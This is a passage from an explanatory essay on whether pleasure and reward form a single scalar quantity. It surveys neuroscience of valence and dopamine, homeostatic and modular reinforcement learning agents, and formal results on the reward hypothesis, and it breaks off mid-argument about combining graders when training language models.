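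Berridge and Kringelbach review brain-scan studies in which food, sex, drugs, loved ones, music and art activated much the same regions. The overlap was far greater than the differences in how these experiences feel would suggest. Activity in the middle part of the orbitofrontal cortex seems to follow pleasure especially closely. When researchers keep a food the same while a person becomes full, activity in this part tracks how pleasant the person says the experience is. A neighbouring part also responds to rewards, but its activity does not reflect such changes in their value.

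Overlapping activity in brain scans makes it more likely that pleasures share a dimension, but doesn't establish that they do. A scanner averages activity over very many neurons, so it might not distinguish neurons that respond to baths from neighboring ones that respond to proofs. A region might also be active because it handles attention or memory during any pleasure. Experiments that directly change "liking" at the hedonic hotspots have mostly tested tastes.

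### Whether good and bad feelings are opposites

Psychologists ask people to rate how they feel more often than they ask what their pleasures have in common. In 1980 James Russell arranged feelings around a circle on a plane with two axes, which he called the circumplex. One axis is valence, which Penn State's textbook chapter *Dimensional Models* defines as how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is. The other is activation, or arousal, which it defines as how intense or calm the emotion is. Excitement is pleasant and activated, contentment is pleasant and calm, and fear is unpleasant and activated. *Core Affect Dynamics*, by Petrolini and Viola, explains that several researchers regard a person's position on these two axes as "core affect", the foundation of emotional life.

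The circumplex represents valence as a single number, from very unpleasant to very pleasant. John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson proposed instead that positivity and negativity are two separate dimensions, which can rise together. *Emotional Valence* (2012) contrasts the two models. The invented ratings below show how much the choice between them matters.

| State | Pleasant, P | Unpleasant, N | P − N | P + N |
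|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delighted | 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Sad and happy at a graduation | 6 | 5 | 1 | 11 |
| Waiting for a bus | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Distressed | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 |

If valence is P − N, the student at her graduation and the person at the bus stop get the same score, but the sum P + N differs between them. Kron, Goldstein and colleagues found that when people rated pleasant and unpleasant feelings on two separate scales, the sum of the ratings was equivalent to how aroused they felt and to the bodily signs of arousal. When people used a single scale from negative to positive, valence and arousal came out as largely separate. Kron and colleagues suggest that the distinction between valence and arousal may come more from how researchers measure emotional experience than from the experience itself.

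The terms "positive affect" and "negative affect" can mislead here. In the scheme that David Watson and Auke Tellegen published in 1985, positive affect means something like enthusiasm and negative affect something like nervous distress. These are roughly the axes of the circumplex turned by 45 degrees. With v for valence and a for arousal,

positive affect = (a + v)/√2 and negative affect = (a − v)/√2

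Someone who is highly aroused but neither pleased nor displeased (a = 1, v = 0) scores 0.71 on both, so moderate scores on both do not show that a person feels good and bad at once. To show that, researchers have to ask about the two feelings directly.

In 2001, Jeff Larsen and colleagues surveyed people going into or coming out of *Life Is Beautiful*, a comic and tragic film about a father and son in a concentration camp. About 10% of those going in said they felt both happy and sad, compared with 44% of those coming out. The feelings may have alternated quickly, and people may have remembered both when they filled in the form. In later experiments, people watched film clips and held down one button whenever they felt happy and another whenever they felt sad. They sometimes held down both at once. This leaves less room for undetected alternation but can't rule it out.

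Pleasant and unpleasant feelings exclude each other most of the time. *Does it matter how you ask?* had people rate photographs for pleasantness and unpleasantness, and the average ratings correlated at −0.87 across pictures. That figure depends on which photographs were used, so it doesn't by itself show that the two feelings lie on one axis. A collection with few bittersweet pictures would produce a strong negative correlation even if everyone who looked at it was capable of mixed feelings.

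Brain imaging has not settled the question either. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* compared valence and arousal with positivity and negativity, and found that the two pairs explained about the same amount of brain activity, mostly in different places. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* could tell emotions such as fear and sadness apart by their brain activity, but largely failed to tell positive emotions from negative ones. It also uses the comparison with volume, since loudness matters to a listener but the brain has no separate system for loud sounds. However, Neuroscience News reports a study of 58 people in which one pattern of brain activity predicted how pleasant or unpleasant lasting pleasure and pain were, and another predicted how intense they were. The results may differ because telling pleasure from pain is easier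 than sorting a whole range of emotions.

A circuit in the amygdala suggests how both camps could be partly right. *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters* (Hagihara and Lüthi, 2024) describes two clusters of neurons that respond differently to good and bad events and inhibit each other. The stronger cluster will usually suppress the weaker, so the two behave something like a single axis most of the time, but both could stay active when neither suppresses the other. It is unknown whether this circuit has anything to do with mixed feelings in people.

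There may be more than two dimensions. In *Levels of Valence*, Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) distinguish several ways in which an event can be good or bad, including how pleasant it is, whether it helps with a goal and whether it is morally right. Eating the last sweet could be pleasant but morally wrong. They propose that these are separate evaluations at a "micro" level, which the brain can combine into an overall valence at a "macro" level. According to AICE, an emotion research centre in Amsterdam, Gerben van Kleef and Disa Sauter think valence explains little about how emotions work. For example, anger and fear are both unpleasant, but anger makes a person advance, while fear makes her retreat.

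### Learning about pain and pleasure separately

Good and bad feeling may rely on separate systems. *On the duality of pain and pleasure processing* (2025), a preprint, uses simulated agents that move around a grid to study what use this separation might have. In ordinary reinforcement learning, avoiding pain is part of seeking reward. The preprint compares agents that learn this way with agents that have separate modules for pleasure and pain. The pleasure module scores each place by the best outcome it can lead to, and the pain module scores it by the worst.

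Suppose a hall leads to a room with two cupboards, one containing a meal worth 10 and the other a trap worth −10, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The ordinary agent calculates the hall's value as if it will choose the better cupboard, so the value is 9 and the trap does not affect it. The agent with two modules stores 9 for pleasure and −9 for pain. If someone removes the meal, the hall's pleasure value should fall, and it can do so without changing the pain value.

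In environments that changed over time, the agents with two modules did better than the single-signal ones. The preprint also describes a mood-like mechanism that shifts control between the modules, which helped the agents adapt quickly. In the hall, an agent that gave pleasure a weight of 0.8 and pain 0.2 would get 5.4 and walk on. With the weights reversed, it would get −5.4 and stay out, without having to relearn anything about the cupboards.

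*A Story of Two Streams* (2019) had tried a related design, in which agents received positive and negative rewards in separate streams. The agents played Pac-Man, and the reward rules changed between batches of games. Some agents had biases modelled on psychiatric conditions, and the fast-switching attention associated with ADHD was especially useful when the reward streams kept flipping.

These results show that separation can help in small artificial worlds that change in ways the experimenters chose. They don't show that animals evolved separate systems for this reason, and the preprint only suggests this as a possibility. Agents may also be able to adapt to a changing world without separate modules. *Exploration Through Introspection* (2026) included a weighted term for pain in an agent's own measure of well-being. In a changing environment, the agent with "chronic" pain adapted faster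 than the one with normal pain, so some of the benefit of separation may come from being hard to satisfy.

Biology provides another reason to expect a separate signal for bad outcomes. At a dopamine neuron's resting rate of about four spikes a second, a half-second pause removes only two, too few to distinguish a pinprick from a broken leg. *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders* describes models that avoid this problem by learning about rewards and punishments separately. Suppose an action brings +5 half the time and −5 the other half. An ordinary learner averages these to 0, the same value it gives an action that does nothing. A learner with separate estimates stores an expected gain of 2.5 and an expected loss of 2.5, which distinguishes the action from one with nothing at stake.

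People often have to use both kinds of learning at once. *Competing value signals impair reward-learning via dopaminergic mechanisms and increase exploration* gives the example of someone who has saved time by cycling to work but has been soaked on several rides. If she thinks only about the time saved, she will cycle under black clouds, and if she thinks only about getting soaked, she will take the bus in sunshine.

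### Turning many needs into one reward

An animal has to keep its food, water, salt and temperature within limits, and a theory with a single reward has to explain how these needs combine into one number. In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin offered a precise explanation, homeostatic reinforcement learning, which also answers Nathaniel Daw's question about where the value of a reward comes from.

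Each need has a set point, the level that is best for the body. The drive, D, is the distance of the body from all its set points together. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, give a general formula, whose simplest version is the ordinary distance from geometry:

D = √(food deficit² + water deficit²)

The reward for an outcome is the amount by which D falls:

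r = D before − D after

If an animal is short of 3 units of food and 4 of water, D is √(9 + 16), or 5. A meal of 3 units removes the food deficit and lowers D from 5 to 4, so the reward is 1. Without the thirst, the same meal would lower D from 3 to 0, so the reward would be 3. The table shows two more cases of the same meal.

| Food deficit | Water deficit | D before the meal | D after the meal | Reward |
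|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 7.2 | 5 | 2.2 |
| 0 (full) | 4 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

A hungrier animal gets more reward from a meal, and a full one is worse off for eating it, since too much food also moves the body away from its set point. Thirst makes food less rewarding because it accounts for most of the distance from the set point, and Yoshida and colleagues note that animals show this kind of competition between needs. The formula also makes the animal averse to risk. If the food deficit is 3, the water deficit is 4 and a whole meal would remove the food deficit, half the meal for certain gives a reward of 0.73, while an even chance of the whole meal or nothing gives 0.5 on average.

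An agent that maximizes this reward also keeps its body close to the set points over time. To see why, write D₀ for the drive now and D₁, D₂ and so on for the drive after each later step. The discounted sum of rewards is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting deficit, D₀, so it gets the most reward by making the discounted total of its future deficits as small as possible. The argument depends on discounting. If the discount factor γ were 1, all the deficits between the first and the last would cancel over a fixed number of steps, and a month of hunger before a final feast would earn as much reward as a month of regular meals. With discounting, the agent can also learn to act before a need arises. In one simulation, an animal that heard a bell before each spell of cold learned to shiver at the bell.

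The theory combines several needs into one number. Hamidi and Deacon, who are critics of scalar reward, accept in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) that having many drives is not in itself an objection to it, because a fixed formula for D can combine them. They think the difficulty comes from needs with lethal limits, which behave more like conditions to satisfy than quantities to trade off. Whether or not they are right, only the reward is a single number. The agent still has to track hunger and thirst separately, because a reward of 1 doesn't indicate which way to walk next.

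### Dopamine neurons that disagree

If dopamine broadcasts δ, all dopamine neurons should signal about the same thing. The tail of the striatum is an exception, since dopamine there followed the mice's actions and hardly responded to water. *Multisystem regulation of reward and addiction* describes how other chemicals also help the brain assign positive and negative value. Researchers have found that even neurons that signal reward prediction errors differ from one another in three ways.

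Some neurons are in effect more optimistic than others. Will Dabney and colleagues proposed this in 2020, taking the idea from distributional reinforcement learning, in which a program learns the whole range of rewards it might get as well as their average. Each neuron has one learning rate for good surprises, α₊, and another for bad ones, α₋. If a cue leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, the neuron's prediction V settles where the upward and downward corrections balance:

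α₊(10 − V) = α₋V

| α₊ : α₋ | Prediction, V | Error when the reward is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 4 | 2 | +3 |
| 1 : 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 4 : 1 | 8 | −3 |

A reward of 5 is more than the first neuron's prediction of 2 and less than the third's prediction of 8. Together, the predictions 2, 5 and 8 reflect variation in the reward. If the reward were always 5, all three predictions would become 5. Dabney and colleagues found the predicted pattern in recordings from mice that received drops of juice or water in seven sizes. Neurons differed in how large a drop had to be before they fired more than usual, and those that needed a larger drop also responded more strongly to rewards that were larger than predicted than to rewards that were smaller.

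Two 2025 papers in *Nature*, by Paul Masset and colleagues and by Margarida Sousa and colleagues, reported that neurons in mice also differ in how steeply they discount future rewards. With a single discount factor, a small reward that comes soon can have the same value as a larger one that comes later. If the discount factor, γ, is 0.5 per second, a reward of 1 after one second and a reward of 4 after three seconds are both worth 0.5. For a second neuron with a γ of 0.9, they are worth 0.9 and 2.9, so the two neurons' signals together distinguish the two rewards. Sousa and colleagues described the result as a map of future rewards across size and time.

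In the third case, different neurons take different features of a situation into account. Rachel Lee and colleagues (2024) developed this idea to explain recordings from mice running through a virtual maze. Some dopamine neurons responded to the animal's position and others to its speed or to what it had seen, but the neurons responded in much the same way to the reward at the end. Lee and colleagues suggested that each neuron computes an error for the part of the predicted value that comes from the features it takes into account. If the rattle of the drawer raises the child's prediction by 6 and the sight of her father in the kitchen lowers it by 2, one neuron signals +6, another signals −2, and the errors add up to the ordinary δ of +4.

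Hamidi and Deacon list this work among the findings that challenge the scalar assumption. It is evidence against a single signal that every synapse receives, but much weaker evidence against a single reward. In Lee's model, the separate errors come from one reward and add up to one error, and Dabney's optimistic and pessimistic neurons encode different predictions of the same quantity. An animal could therefore have a thousand different dopamine signals and still be learning about one quantity. The dopamine errors about unrewarded sounds in Costa's rats are a more serious difficulty for the idea of a single reward, because those errors could not have been about reward.

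Hamidi and Deacon also cite a 2025 study that found several independent pathways carrying reward signals from inside the body, upstream of the dopamine neurons. This comes closer to separate rewards for separate needs. But if those pathways all converge on the same neurons, the signals may still be added together.

### A separate learner for each need

Engineers can build an agent that never adds up its rewards and test how well it performs. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) put agents in a small grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. Each agent had four internal levels that slowly ran down, and it had to keep all of them near a set point of 5. One kind of agent was a single network that received the fall in its total drive as its reward. The other kind had four smaller networks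 with the same total number of adjustable weights. Each of these networks received the full input but was rewarded for only one of the four levels.

The four networks controlled one body, so the agent had to combine their outputs into a single move. Each network gave every possible move a value, and the agent added up the values and took the move with the highest total. Suppose there are only two networks, one for food and one for water. The food network gives 3 to going left, 0 to going right and 2 to going up, and the water network gives 0, 3 and 2. The totals are 3, 3 and 4, so the agent goes up, although each network gave a higher value to another move.

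The agent with four networks learned to keep its levels steady sooner than the agent with a single network. It also needed almost no random exploration, while the single network did well only if it spent thousands of steps trying moves at random. Dulberg and colleagues think that the networks made each other explore, because when the food network determined the agent's move, it could take the agent to places the water network would never have chosen. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one internal level at 20, far above anything the agents had encountered. The single network lost control of the other three levels and did not clearly recover, but the agent with four networks was almost unaffected.

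In some ways the comparison favored the single network, because Dulberg and colleagues chose the discount factor that suited it best and used the same one for both agents. But the rewards differed, so the two agents were not pursuing exactly the same goal. With the settings used, deficits of 3 and 4 gave the single network a drive of √(3⁴ + 4⁴), or about 18.4, while the separate drives were 3² and 4², which add up to 25. Some of the difference in performance could come from this mismatch.

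The group's follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested more environments and more needs. The modular agents again explored without being told to and coped better with change, and they kept working well as the number of needs grew. The paper suggests that similar advantages may explain why people have often described having several selves, though simulations of agents on a grid can make this explanation only a little more probable.

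### Whether choice needs a common currency

A defender of the single number can reply that, despite all this variety, an animal still has to choose what to do. It can't go to the river and the orchard at the same time, so it needs a common currency to compare water with fruit. Shuman and colleagues give the example of deciding whether to call one's mother or do the laundry, and list researchers since the 1970s who have proposed that valence is the currency. The physiologist Michel Cabanac argued in 1992 that pleasure serves as this currency.

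Some animals do seem to combine different kinds of signals before they act. *Convergence-divergence circuits for multimodal integration of innate and learned opponent valences* traces a circuit that does this in the fruit fly. Attractive and repellent signals from several senses, both inborn and learned, meet in the same neurons, which turn them into much simpler signals for action. Hagihara and Lüthi suggest that their two amygdala clusters could likewise combine good and bad signals to guide behaviour.

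Even if every choice requires a comparison on one scale, the brain could still learn about its needs separately and compare them only when it makes a choice. Dulberg's modular agent works this way. Each of its networks learns from a reward that the others do not receive. The agent then adds up the networks' values for each move, which gives it a common currency without a common reward.

An animal may not need a common currency to choose between options. It could follow a rule that puts safety first and considers food only where there is no sign of a cat. Plans could also compete directly, each suppressing the others until one is left, without any neuron recording what the options were worth. A defender could call the strength of each plan a currency in a thin sense, but it might apply only to a single choice and bear no relation to what the same options were worth an hour earlier. Benjamin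 Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not compute economic values at all, and Dulberg and colleagues cite them in questioning whether the brain uses a common currency.

Economists also argue for a single scale on the grounds that others can exploit an agent without one, by offering it a series of trades that it accepts until it has lost something and gained nothing. *Selection processes for subagents* points out that a market can avoid this without behaving like a single agent. Suppose one part of an animal guards food and another guards water, and the animal accepts a swap only if neither part loses. Holding 5 units of food and 2 of water, it refuses to swap them for 2 of food and 5 of water. It would also refuse the reverse. If it had one score for everything, the two bundles would have to be tied, and adding a unit of food to the first should make it better than the second.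 But an animal holding 2 of food and 5 of water also refuses 6 of food and 2 of water. No single score fits these choices, yet no series of trades can leave the animal with a loss.

An animal that never trades one need against another would refuse a whole orchard if getting it meant losing one sip of water. At a fork between the river and the orchard, it would have no way to decide. A real animal has to go somewhere, so it needs some way to choose, though habit or chance could settle the choice as well as a score could.

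The common currency for choice doesn't have to be pleasure, although Cabanac proposed that it is. If something in the coldspot rats was ranking food against their other options, it ranked food higher as their "liking" fell.

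## When one number can stand for what an agent wants

The designer of a chess program can express everything she wants from it in one number, 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. It is much less obvious that one number could capture everything she wants from a household robot, or everything a squirrel wants. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that it always can. His reward hypothesis, which *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022) quotes in full, is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" is "well thought of" as maximizing "the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal", called the reward.

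This is a much stronger claim than that an agent can rank its options. A cumulative sum adds up the rewards of different moments, so a good morning can make up for a bad afternoon. An expected value is an average weighted by probability, so an even chance of 0 or 10 counts the same as a certain 5. The agent also receives the signal step by step, so something has to be able to work out the reward for each step as it happens.

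In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton went beyond goals to make a stronger claim, that intelligence and all its abilities serve to maximize reward. On their view, a squirrel's abilities to see, climb and remember where it hid its nuts can all come from pursuing a single reward, such as not being hungry. In their boldest example, an agent gets +1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, it might have to learn about tides, invent machines, persuade people to help and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation.

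This claim doesn't follow from Sutton's hypothesis, because it could be that every goal can be expressed as a reward but no simple reward would ever make an agent clever. The claim also doesn't depend on the hypothesis, because the pebble collector could become clever even if some goals can't be expressed as a reward.

### A reply, and an answer to it

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that intelligent agents maximize reward but deny that the reward can be a single number. A squirrel, for example, has to eat, drink, avoid pain and reproduce, and these aims conflict. They think one number might be enough for learning facts or imitating others, but not for the full human use of language, because a speaker may want to persuade a friend today and keep his trust next year. They also argue that an agent trained on one number adapts badly when priorities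 change, whereas one that learns about food and danger separately can change how much weight it gives each.

Some of their biological arguments are weaker. They conclude that no single signal could combine pain and hunger, because pain needs an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours. But a formula can weight pain heavily now and give hunger more weight as the hours pass, provided the agent's state includes how hungry it is. Hamidi and Deacon, who also reject scalar reward, concede that weights can depend on context in this way.

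The strongest answer to Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley starts from the agent they propose instead in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*. That agent receives a list of rewards, one for each objective, and a function that combines them into a single score, which it uses to choose its actions. They acknowledge that this also ends in one number, although the agent does the combining itself. They recall that Sutton told them, after a talk they gave in 2015, that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem". Perhaps he meant that an agent has one goal once it has settled how much each objective counts in every combination. The dispute is then about whether an agent can always settle that, and whether the designer can deliver the result step by step as reward.

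### Why weighted sums miss the middle

Silver and colleagues write that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Suppose a diner scores three dishes for taste and health. Cake gets (1, 0), boiled kale gets (0, 1) and a stew gets (0.4, 0.4). None of the three beats another on both scores. If taste has a weight of w and health a weight of 1 − w, the totals are

cake: w  kale: 1 − w  stew: 0.4w + 0.4(1 − w) = 0.4

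Since w and 1 − w add up to 1, at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The diner therefore never chooses the stew, and switches from kale directly to cake as w passes 0.5. The diner would choose a better stew, scoring (0.6, 0.6), for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

If the diner instead rates each dish by the lower of its two scores, cake and kale get 0 and the original stew gets 0.4, so the diner chooses the stew. Each dish still has a single number, so the example is an argument against adding the scores, not against scalar reward.

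Whether the stew is the best choice depends on how often she eats there. If she flips a coin between cake and kale at each visit, she averages 0.5 for taste and 0.5 for health, which beats the stew on both. But if every meal has to be balanced, cake and kale are both worthless. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley distinguish these cases by the order of the calculation. Scoring each outcome and then averaging gives 0 for the coin and 0.4 for the stew. Averaging first and then scoring gives 0.5 for the coin and 0.4 for the stew. An agent that receives its reward as one combined number can only use the first method. That method is right for a patient who needs both her heart and her kidneys, since a treatment that saves only one of them, at random, would be no use to her.

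Combining goals into one reward is harder in long tasks. Suppose a robot should gather as much food as possible, provided it has at least ten litres of water left at the end. Its water can rise above ten litres and later fall below, so the designer can work out the combined reward only when the task is over. The robot then has to learn from a single late reward, and it has to keep running totals of food and water as part of its state. Vamplew and colleagues ask why an agent that already keeps separate totals should not learn from them directly. This is a good engineering argument, but Sutton's hypothesis is not about how fast an agent learns.

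### Five conditions on preferences

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out which goals a reward can represent. They treated a goal as a set of preferences among histories and among gambles over histories. A history is everything an agent observes and does up to some point. They proved that a reward depending only on the latest step can represent a goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. Four of the axioms come from the rational choice theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s.

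Completeness requires that, for any two gambles, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. An animal that never trades food for water breaks this axiom, because it refuses some swaps in both directions without being indifferent. Some people's preferences between justice and mercy may be incomplete in the same way.

Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution also violates completeness, because species in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no common ranking. That may be a good reason not to rank species, but completeness concerns one agent's preferences among its own possible histories. A single grasshopper might well be able to rank any two meadows it could live in.

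Transitivity means that an agent which likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. Suppose a shopper is comparing kettles that cost $10, $20 and $30, each a little better than the one before. He takes the better kettle if the prices differ by $10 and the cheaper one if they differ by more. He prefers the $20 kettle to the $10 one and the $30 kettle to the $20 one, but the $10 kettle to the $30 one, so no scores for the three kettles could fit his choices.

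According to the independence axiom, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer a coin flip between an apple and chocolate to the same coin flip between a banana and chocolate. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal that limits an average can break this axiom. To illustrate with their numbers, suppose a risky trip brings an animal 1 unit of food and a safety score of −1, while a quiet trip brings no food and a safety score of +1. The animal wants as much food as possible, as long as its average safety score is at least 0.

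| Plan | Average food | Average safety | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: risky half the time, quiet half the time | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |
| B: always risky | 1 | −1 | No |
| Coin flip between plan A and a quiet trip | 0.25 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Coin flip between plan B and a quiet trip | 0.5 | 0 | Yes |

The animal prefers plan A to plan B because B exceeds the limit on how much danger it will accept. When a coin flip may replace either plan with a quiet trip, the animal prefers B, because the chance of a quiet trip brings B's overall danger within that limit.

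The continuity axiom requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A rat that will not accept the slightest extra risk from a cat for any amount of food breaks this axiom. Let A be a feast, B a crumb and C being eaten. The rat prefers a certain feast to the crumb, but it prefers the crumb to any gamble that includes C, so no gamble is exactly as good as the crumb. Vamplew and colleagues call such a ranking lexicographic, because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same.

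A designer can often reproduce the rat's choices with a large penalty for being eaten. If the rat has only a limited number of plans, some penalty will be large enough. But with a penalty of 1,000, a one-in-a-million risk of being eaten lowers a plan's expected reward by only 0.001, so the designer's agent would take that risk for a crumb worth 0.01. Any fixed penalty fails in this way if the risks can be as small as we like.

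These four axioms alone imply that every history has a single number, its utility u, and that the agent prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected utility. A designer could turn utility into reward by setting the reward at each step to the amount by which that step raised the utility of the agent's history. The rewards would add up to the utility of the whole history. But to work out each reward, the designer might have to remember everything that had happened since the beginning.

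The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, removes the need for this memory. Let t be one step, and let A and B be two ways in which things could continue after it. Bowling and colleagues state the axiom in terms of gambles, but in terms of utility it is

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · [u(A) − u(B)]

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1. Whatever has just happened may shrink the difference between two futures, but it can't reverse it. If B is the empty history, with a utility of 0, and r(t) is the utility of t on its own, the equation becomes

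u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(A)

Applying this to each step in turn gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …, which is the return used in reinforcement learning, with a discount that can vary from step to step.

A love of variety breaks this axiom. Someone may prefer a drama today if she watched a comedy yesterday, but a comedy if she watched a drama, so yesterday's film reverses her preference. An event that made everything after it matter twice as much would also break the axiom, because γ(t) would have to be 2.

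The theorem replaces the question of whether all goals are rewards with the question of whether all goals satisfy these axioms, so it doesn't settle Sutton's hypothesis. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have shown that people often don't choose as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory requires. Bowling and colleagues reply that a person could have a consistent goal and pursue it badly. This reply defends Sutton's hypothesis, which is about goals, but not the scalar claim, which is about what drives behaviour. If the shopper's choices go round in a circle, he is not choosing by a fixed score for each kettle, however consistent his goals may be.

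### Two rooms with two buttons

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no Markov reward can express. A Markov reward is one that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. Precup and Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*, which was published the same year.

One of the impossible tasks has only two states and two actions. A robot alternates between two rooms, starting in room 1, and presses a red or a green button on each visit. Its owner wants it to press the same colour in both rooms, but doesn't care which. Let a and b be the rewards for red and green in room 1, and c and d the rewards for red and green in room 2. A robot that always presses the same button in a given room receives the same pair of rewards repeatedly, so its return is the amount in the table divided by 1 − γ².

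| Button in room 1 | Button in room 2 | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | a + γc |
| Green | Green | b + γd |
| Red | Green | a + γd |
| Green | Red | b + γc |

The amounts for the two matching policies add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the amounts for the two mixed policies. Suppose both matching policies are optimal, so each has an amount of M. The amounts for the mixed policies then also add up to 2M. Neither can be above M, because M is the highest possible amount, so both must equal M. Any Markov reward that makes both matching policies optimal therefore makes the mixed ones optimal too.

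The owner might drop the requirement that the two matching policies tie, and ask only that both do better than both mixed ones. This is also impossible, because the two pairs have the same total. Abel and colleagues report that changing the discount factor, or how the agent moves between the two states, does not help. They give a similar example of a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

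*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) states the general rule. A Markov reward can make a set of policies, and no others, optimal only if the set consists of every policy that follows some list of allowed actions for each state. No such list can express "the same colour in both rooms", because what the robot may do in room 2 depends on what it does in room 1. The rule also means that no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors equally often the only optimal policy, because if mixing the three is optimal, always playing rock is too.

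Adding the last colour pressed to the robot's state solves the button problem, because its owner can then give a reward of 1 for pressing the same colour again and 0 for changing. The first press earns 0. With γ at 0.9, a robot that keeps to one colour earns 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …, or 9, and one that alternates earns 0. In the terms of Bowling and colleagues, the original task violates the fifth axiom, and adding the last colour to the state removes the violation.

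Memory can also help some agents that are averse to risk. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 point at random, with equal odds, and then chooses to add 0 or 1. It values a policy by the average total minus three times the variance of the total. If it always adds 1, its total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so the policy is worth 0.75. If it adds 1 only after receiving 0, its total is always 1, so the policy is worth 1. The agent can follow this better policy only if it remembers what it first received.

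But too much memory makes learning impractical. After twenty presses of a red or green button there are more than a million possible histories, and the robot would rarely meet the same one twice. The hypothesis also risks becoming empty. If a reward can depend on the whole past in any way, we can invent one that gives a point for whatever an agent does, and then even a falling stone maximizes reward. The hypothesis explains something only if the reward is simpler than the behaviour. Vamplew and colleagues similarly object that describing the squirrel's behaviour as maximizing a reward for survival doesn't help anyone design a reward that would produce it.

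Even with unlimited memory, a reward cannot capture a goal about what an agent would do in a situation that never arises. The owner of a building might want a guard who would raise the alarm in a fire. If there is never a fire, a good guard and a bad one can produce the same history, and they would then receive the same reward. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals by assumption, since they compare policies only by the histories that result.

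*The Reward Hypothesis is False* argues that multi-objective, risk-averse and modal tasks include many natural goals that no scalar Markov reward can express. Modal tasks concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot might be required always to be able to get back to its charger. An owner with a map could reward the robot only in places from which there is a way back, but the same rewards would be wrong in another building. Abel and colleagues similarly proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them.

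They also tested how common impossible tasks are. For small artificial worlds, typically with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies at a time and used an efficient algorithm to check whether any reward fitted each set. In nearly every kind of world they tried, no reward fitted some of the sets, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are a poor guide to the goals people have, but the experiment shows that the two-room example is not a rare exception.

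### Conditions instead of amounts

The robot's owner could also express the task with two rewards and no memory. The first reward is 1 for pressing red in room 1, −1/γ for pressing red in room 2 and 0 for pressing green in either room. The second reward is the negative of the first. The owner accepts any policy for which neither return is negative. If the robot presses red in both rooms, the first reward adds up to 1 − γ/γ = 0 for each round trip, and the second also adds up to 0. If it presses green in both, both returns are 0. If it presses red in one room and green in the other, one of the returns is negative. A robot that pressed buttons at random could still pass on average, but among policies that always use the same button in a given room, only those that use the same colour in both rooms pass.

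Bowling and colleagues report that Miura proved a general version of this result in 2022, showing that Markov rewards with several dimensions can express strictly more goals than scalar ones. They add that the extra goals break at least one of the axioms. Someone who regards the axioms as part of what it means to have a goal can consistently deny that these are goals, but that makes the reward hypothesis partly a matter of definition.

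Hamidi and Deacon argue that bodily needs with lethal limits have this form, which they call a minimal criterion. Their example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget. The animal with the risky and quiet trips has such a goal, and its best policy is to choose the risky trip at random half the time. When an agent maximizes expected scalar reward, one of its best policies always involves no randomness, so no scalar reward can represent this animal's goal in the same situation.

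The mathematics is sound, but it only works if the limit applies to an average. Freezing to death happens within a single history, so a designer can give every such history a very low utility. The animal would then weigh a small risk of freezing against a large meal, without breaking any of the first four axioms. By contrast, an animal with a survival budget of 1% would refuse a 1.1% risk of death however much food it could gain, and would see no benefit in lowering its risk from 1% to 0.5%. Lethal limits alone don't show that any animal chooses this way, so experiments would have to establish whether one does.

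### What a sum hides during training

A developer training a language model often wants to reward several things. Suppose one grader scores its answers for correctness and another for politeness. A correct but rude answer scores (1, 0) and a wrong but polite one scores (0, 1), so both have a summed reward of 1. If the average is also 1, both answers have an advantage of 0 and the model learns nothing from either, even though it could have learned from what each did well and badly.

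Keeping the two scores apart is not enough to fix this. In the usual policy-gradient update, the advantage multiplies the gradient, g, of the log-probability of the whole answer. If the two graders give advantages of A₁ and A₂, then

A₁ · g + A₂ · g = (A₁ + A₂) · g

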